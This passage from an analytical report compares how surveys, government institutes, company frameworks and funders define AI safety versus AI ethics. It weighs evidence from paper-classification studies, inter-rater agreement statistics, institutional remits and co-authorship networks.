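Conference surveys also miss some of this work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is a hand-built list of about 800 links to papers, blog posts and company documents. It covers technical work meant to prevent large unintended effects from future systems, so it requires harm on a similar scale to the IAPS definition but leaves out misuse. The review has a whole section on control, a subject on which Silva and Oduro found two papers in six years. It also notes that OpenAI now puts much of its public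 safety work into the long reports that accompany new models, called system cards, which a conference survey would not find. The 28 papers are therefore decent evidence that catastrophic topics are rare at the main conferences, but weak evidence of how rare they are in the field as a whole.

### How well the language models sorted the papers

Three of the four surveys relied on a language model's reading of titles and abstracts, so their counts depend on how accurate that reading was. Silva and Oduro checked it most thoroughly, by having a second model from a different company repeat both stages on samples of papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage.

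They agreed less on the second stage, which asked whether safety or ethics was at least one of a paper's main goals. This test matters because it reduced the safety class from 3,172 papers to 2,182. The models agreed on 85% of papers, but most papers pass, so two models that answered at random in the same proportions would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

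κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Silva and Oduro report a kappa of 0.46, which is moderate on the usual scale. Agreement was 0.85, but the kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 0.72. Another statistic, less affected when most answers are the same, gave 0.79. They reasonably call this test their weakest label, and its weakness makes the total of 2,182 less certain than it looks.

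One of the two then examined all 131 cases in the samples where the models disagreed on an important label, and sided with the original model in 96 of them (73%). But at the first stage, the original model was right in only 12 of 30 disputed cases. In the other 18, it had kept a paper it should have dropped, an error the second stage is meant to correct. The main weakness of the check is that nobody looked at papers on which both models agreed, and two models can make the same mistake, especially when they follow the same prompt.

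The other surveys give less evidence that their labels are accurate. The tracker's compilers adjusted their prompt until they thought the results were fair, and they publish the model's reasoning for every paper so that others can object, but the post reports no error rate. Strauss and colleagues don't report a human check of their labels. They also give three different names for the OpenAI model that did the sorting, which makes the sorting harder to repeat.

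The IAPS definition may be hard to automate. The tracker's compilers considered scoring each paper for its relevance to existential risk, but gave up because language models were poor at it and people sometimes disagreed with one another. Relevance to large-scale risk is somewhat easier to judge, but it requires the same kind of judgement.

### The nearest thing to a fair comparison

Isolating the effect of a definition requires applying two definitions to the same papers and changing nothing else, which none of these surveys did. Silva and Oduro came closest when they compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, whose definition of safety also includes robustness, uncertainty, verification and explainability. The two datasets share 4,317 papers. The table shows how Silva and Oduro, using their narrower definition, labeled the papers in each of Roytburg and Miller's categories.

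| Broader category | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies mostly agree about ethics but not about safety. Of the 2,226 papers that the broader study classed as safety or explainability, only about 580, roughly a quarter, stayed in the safety class. Most of the papers that moved to reliability moved because of the definition. The reclassification is more doubtful for the third of safety papers that moved to general machine learning. Silva and Oduro say that these papers use safety terms in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where an agent avoids actions it knows little about. Some of them may be about preventing accidents, but a person would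 have to read them to tell.

A broad definition should include nearly everything that a narrow one does, but only about 680 of the 3,172 papers that Silva and Oduro's first stage classed as safety were among the matched papers. The broader study doesn't cover NeurIPS and ICML for 2025, and about 1,100 of its papers had no match, but these gaps are probably too small to explain all of the 2,500 missing papers. The broader study's keyword list and model must have overlooked many papers that the narrow definition includes. The search method therefore hid most of the effect of the definition, which helps to explain why the broader definition produced a share of only 3.4%, compared with 3.1% for the narrow one.

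### Designing a proper test

A proper test could use Silva and Oduro's corpus, which they plan to release, along with a separate sample of preprints and company reports to cover work that conferences leave out. The test would also have to avoid the problems described above.

The IAPS and harm-based definitions differ in several ways, so comparing how much research each finds would show the size of the gap but not which differences cause it. A more informative comparison would start by counting the research that fits each of four rules: aimed at large-scale harm, relevant to large-scale harm, aimed at any harm, and relevant to any harm. A further count could exclude work done after an AI system's release.

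A rule based on relevance also needs a limit on how indirect a paper's connection to safety can be. The wording could come from *How we define AI safety tools*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory, which maintains data on AI research. Its definition requires safety to be the main subject and the work to be "directly and proximately related" to making AI systems perform as intended with few side effects. A short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated paper isn't enough.

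The same model should then classify every paper as yes or no under each rule, in separate runs so that one answer can't influence the next. Silva and Oduro's model had to assign each paper to a single class, so a paper on racial bias in a safety filter could count as ethics or safety but not both, even though it is plainly safety research under a harm-based definition.

Two people who haven't seen the model's answers should independently read a sample, and they should report how often they agree before they settle their differences. The sample has to include papers that the model rejected. If the model accepts *A* papers and rejects *R*, and the readers judge that a share *a* of the accepted papers and a share *r* of the rejected ones belong, the corrected count is

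*N* = *aA* + *rR*.

Suppose the model accepts 3,000 of the 69,290 papers and the readers confirm 80% of a sample of them, which gives 2,400. If the readers also find that 0.5% of the rejected papers belong, that adds 331, for a corrected count of 2,731. Even a small error rate among the rejected papers matters because there are so many of them. If the readers checked 300 rejected papers and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or more than 600 papers. It would make sense to read more of the rejected papers that contain words such as "risk" or "attack", where mistakes are more likely, and to weight the results accordingly.

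The results should show how many papers each definition finds and which papers each pair of definitions has in common. Two definitions could each find 3,000 papers but have only 1,000 in common, and a funder who looked only at the totals would think it made no difference which one to use.

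## What institutes, companies and funders leave out when they choose a definition

When a government institute or a company adopts a definition, it hires staff, builds tests and awards grants to suit it. If the definition is wrong, those decisions are much harder to undo than a survey's mistake, which somebody else can correct by sorting the papers again.

### The British institute before and after its new name

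In November 2023 Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* lists four areas of risk the institute planned to evaluate: misuse, societal impacts, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control. By early 2024 the institute had recruited Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, to lead its work on societal impacts.

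Like the harm-based definition, this remit covered small harms as well as large ones, but only those from the most advanced models. An old, simple program that unfairly rejected loan applications would not have concerned the institute.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that he wanted it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. The institute would still consider risks "from the models themselves", but it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle wrote that his department was addressing these through other work, including the Fairness Innovation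 Challenge, which supports solutions to bias and discrimination.

People disagreed about how much had changed. Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as insisting that its focus had been on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, which named bias as one of the risks it would explore. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Kyle as saying the institute's work "won't change", but also reported concern from experts including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. The renamed institute's 2025 research agenda still included work on how AI influences people and how well society can withstand its effects, so some research on societal harm continued.

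The institute's new remit depends on the cause of a harm rather than its size, so "security" here doesn't mean "large-scale". The cause must be a criminal, a hostile state or a model that people cannot control. The remit therefore covers an AI-assisted fraud against one pensioner but not a chatbot that marks down Black applicants for thousands of employers. It probably also excludes the hypothetical chatbot whose faulty medical advice kills 12 people a week, even though Kyle said the institute would study "the most serious risks".

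In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It warns that advanced models used in defence carry security risks of their own because attackers can exploit the models' weaknesses. A remit built around criminals and hostile states could easily miss dangers from the government's own use of AI.

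### The American institute and the case for specialising

The US AI Safety Institute started much smaller than Britain's. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) put the US institute's funding at $10 million for 2024/2025 and its staff at about a dozen, while Britain had committed around £100 million until 2030. The US institute originally described its concerns as risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

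In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign AI systems. Individual rights were no longer on the list. The word "demonstrable" may also exclude some very large risks, since nobody can demonstrate a loss of control over a system that doesn't exist yet. The department also told the centre to guard against foreign regulation it considered burdensome for American companies, a task that has little to do with safety under either definition.

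Even before the renamings, neither institute had general responsibility for AI or any power to regulate it. According to Araujo, Fort and Guest, writing for IAPS, one reason is that AI affects every part of the economy, and the agencies that already oversee each part are better placed to handle most of those effects. They argue that governments also need a dedicated body to keep up with advanced models, which change quickly. But they report critics' concern that such specialised institutes may neglect fairness and bias.

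Specialists in large-scale risks can work within an organisation that has a broader remit. The European Union's AI Office, for example, has a unit for AI safety but also regulates the wider AI market.

### The hazards in company frameworks

AI companies have mostly settled on three hazards in their published frontier safety frameworks. Silva and Oduro list these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and loss of control.

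Only NVIDIA's framework and that of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, have a trigger for discrimination. Cohere's covers "harm in ordinary, non-malicious use", including discriminatory outcomes. This wording could also cover the faulty medical advice, which frameworks limited to weapons, attacks and loss of control leave out.

Companies have a practical reason to keep to the usual list. They can plan to act once a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but every language model already has some bias, so they would have to decide how much is too much. NVIDIA avoids setting a number by sending such cases to an ethics committee, which suggests that a framework can include discrimination without the kind of threshold used for weapons.

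A company may also deal with bias under other policies, such as its rules for customers or its routine tests before release, so the omission shows only that discrimination does not trigger action under most frameworks. Silva and Oduro claim more broadly that the frameworks determine which evaluations companies build, and that these evaluations affect which research gets funded and published. That is plausible, but they don't trace any test or grant back to a framework.

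### An Indian taxonomy that leaves out catastrophe

A definition can also be narrow in the opposite direction. In *ASTRA*, a February white paper, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) propose a taxonomy of AI safety risks for India. Most of the researchers work at Ashoka University, and the paper is not government policy. The team collected cases from education and lending and grouped them into 37 kinds of risk.

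Aggarwal and colleagues describe harms that they argue are missing from taxonomies from richer countries. Many of their cases would interest few people who work on large-scale risks. In one, credit models trained on the histories of upper-caste city dwellers repeat caste exclusion in loan decisions. In another, a school's face-recognition register fails to upload during an internet outage, and a government database marks the school as closed until the connection returns. Many Indians also use initials to hide their caste, which makes both privacy and bias harder to assess with tools designed elsewhere.

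They exclude "existential or catastrophic risks that remain speculative in India's current deployment landscape". These include AI systems that escape human oversight or pursue a badly specified goal without limit. They also include more familiar possibilities, such as economy-wide job losses, a decades-long decline in people's ability to think for themselves, and foreign control of data and computing power.

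The taxonomy excludes all of these risks for lack of evidence from the Indian public systems it covers. Under another test that Aggarwal and colleagues use, a risk counts as a safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. A badly specified goal would pass that test, so the demand for present evidence is what excludes it. This demand suits someone checking school software, because the school can correct most mistakes after they happen. It would suit a national institute much less well, because the institute would have to wait for the first case of every new harm, and people may not recover from some of those harms.

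The taxonomy doesn't consistently stay within its stated scope. It still lists dangerous capabilities, such as explaining how to make harmful biological compounds. It also includes unemployment and concentrated computing power, although the statement of scope excludes the largest versions of both.

The table applies four scopes to the same harms. Several entries are judgements, because none of the bodies has ruled on these cases.

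| Harm | British institute, 2023 | British institute, 2025 | Most company frameworks | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased ranking of job applicants | In | Out | Out | In |
| Faulty medical advice from a chatbot | Probably in | Probably out | Out | In |
| Fraud with the help of AI | In | In | Usually out | In |
| Help with a biological weapon | In | In | In | In, as a dangerous capability |
| A system that escapes human control | In | In | In | Out |

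### What funders ask for

The British institute's grants changed along with its remit. In May 2024, when the institute still had its old name, the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* invited research on how to reduce AI's effects on society and how institutions and infrastructure could adapt to AI. One suggested project would limit the spread of fake images and misinformation by changing the platforms that carry them, rather than the models that produce them.

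In 2025, the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced the first funding call under the new name, with up to £200,000 for projects to harden critical industries, prevent misuse, and ensure oversight and control of highly capable systems.

A researcher studying how employers could catch biased rankings would have had a reasonable case under the 2024 call but a very weak one under the 2025 call. The original proposal to train the bias out of the hiring chatbot might have failed under both, because the 2024 programme took a wide view of harm but was meant for work on the setting around AI.

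The 2024 call is closer to the harm-based definition and the 2025 call is closer to the large-scale-risk definition, but neither matches the IAPS version. Delaney and colleagues exclude systemic safety, so they would leave out most of the 2024 programme and the part of the 2025 programme that protects critical industries. A funder can therefore focus on severe risks without adopting the IAPS limits on which kinds of work count.

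Delaney and colleagues mapped company research partly to help governments and charities fund what companies neglect, so that other lines of research would already exist if the companies' preferred methods failed. They also advise funders to support some projects that will probably fail but would make a very large difference if they worked.

But it would be too simple to rule out everything companies already do. Interpretability was the second-largest category in the survey, yet Delaney and colleagues suggest that universities may be particularly well suited to it, because the work doesn't need the largest models and produces publishable papers.

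A survey of neglected research can show gaps only in the areas its definition covers, so a foundation could not learn from the IAPS survey that company research on deployed systems was lacking.

### How far apart the research communities are

Leaving bias to ethics researchers could work well if they exchange results with safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller looked for signs of this exchange in co-authorship. They built a network of 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in their dataset, linked co-authors, and used keywords to label each person as safety, ethics or mixed.

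Their headline figure, that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community, seems to leave out every collaboration that involves a mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51% of the network. With those collaborations excluded, the figure exactly matches the two others they report, that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations are with their own group. The authors who aren't mixed are clearly divided, since random pairing would keep only about half of their collaborations within one group, but the headline figure doesn't cover mixed authors. Some mixed authors may not work in both fields, because anyone whose papers contain keywords from both lists gets that label.

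Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the safety and ethics communities depends on a few well-connected people. They measured the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. They then shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and measured again to see what would happen by chance.

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
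| Shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Most of the dependence on a few people remains after shuffling, so it mainly reflects co-authorship in general, where prolific researchers connect everyone else. The last row is better evidence of a split between safety and ethics, although the gap is modest.

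Researchers can also learn from papers by people they have never worked with. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined whether AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, research laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each available paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They used these scores to sort the papers into four groups.

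| Group | How the papers treat the other field | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little or no discussion, and little use of its ideas | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | They connect the two fields' concerns without discussing the other field's positions in depth | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | They discuss its positions and combine ideas from both | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
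| Radical confrontation | They discuss its positions mainly to reject them | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on making a robot cope with unfamiliar rooms may not mention AI ethics because the subject didn't arise in the work. The total of 95.4% is better read as a measure of how often papers don't discuss the other field, whatever the reason.

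The scores are also uncertain. When the two researchers scored 272 papers, their agreement with the model was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. These rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures aren't an independent check. Still, even a fairly large error would leave most papers in the first group. Simpler evidence supports the same conclusion, since three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

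### A division of labour, or harms that nobody owns

Safety and ethics researchers can cover all harms between them without working together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some advantages in separation, because researchers can avoid divisive arguments, concentrate on concrete results and protect their funding from political disputes. The two fields also use different evidence, since a researcher testing a model's knowledge of pathogens has little need to interview rejected job applicants. Silva and Oduro found that 9.8% of ethics papers drew on data from participants, compared with 1.1% of safety papers, and that 4.9% drew on audits, compared with 0.4%.

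The growth of safety research has not reduced ethics research overall. In Silva and Oduro's survey, the number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share of all papers stayed between 5% and 7%. This supports the idea of a division of labour, at least for well-known harms such as biased hiring, which have their own specialists and conferences.

The strongest evidence against it comes from harms that safety measures cause. Silva and Oduro cite studies in which alignment training and filters for toxic language harmed users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. All of these studies presented the problem as an ethical one. A safety team could therefore improve a filter by its own metrics while researchers in another field recorded the damage, and neither group would be responsible for weighing the improvement against the harm.

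The few papers that connect the fields rarely cover this kind of engineering. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that none of the 59 papers in the bridging group addressed robustness or resistance to attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Only six of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group addressed whether individually safe AI systems might be dangerous together. The rest of the literature may cover that subject, but Delaney and colleagues expect companies to neglect it.

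Papers also can't show whether anyone has the authority to act on a harm. Budgets and access to models are better evidence of that. Kyle did not simply abandon bias, since he named other programmes for it. But he gave no budget for them in his letter, and he did not say whether their staff could examine models before release, as the institute does. If they cannot, they will often find a bias only after employers have started using the model. He also did not say who else would handle accidents like the faulty medical advice. A health regulator might, but only if its powers cover general-purpose chatbots.
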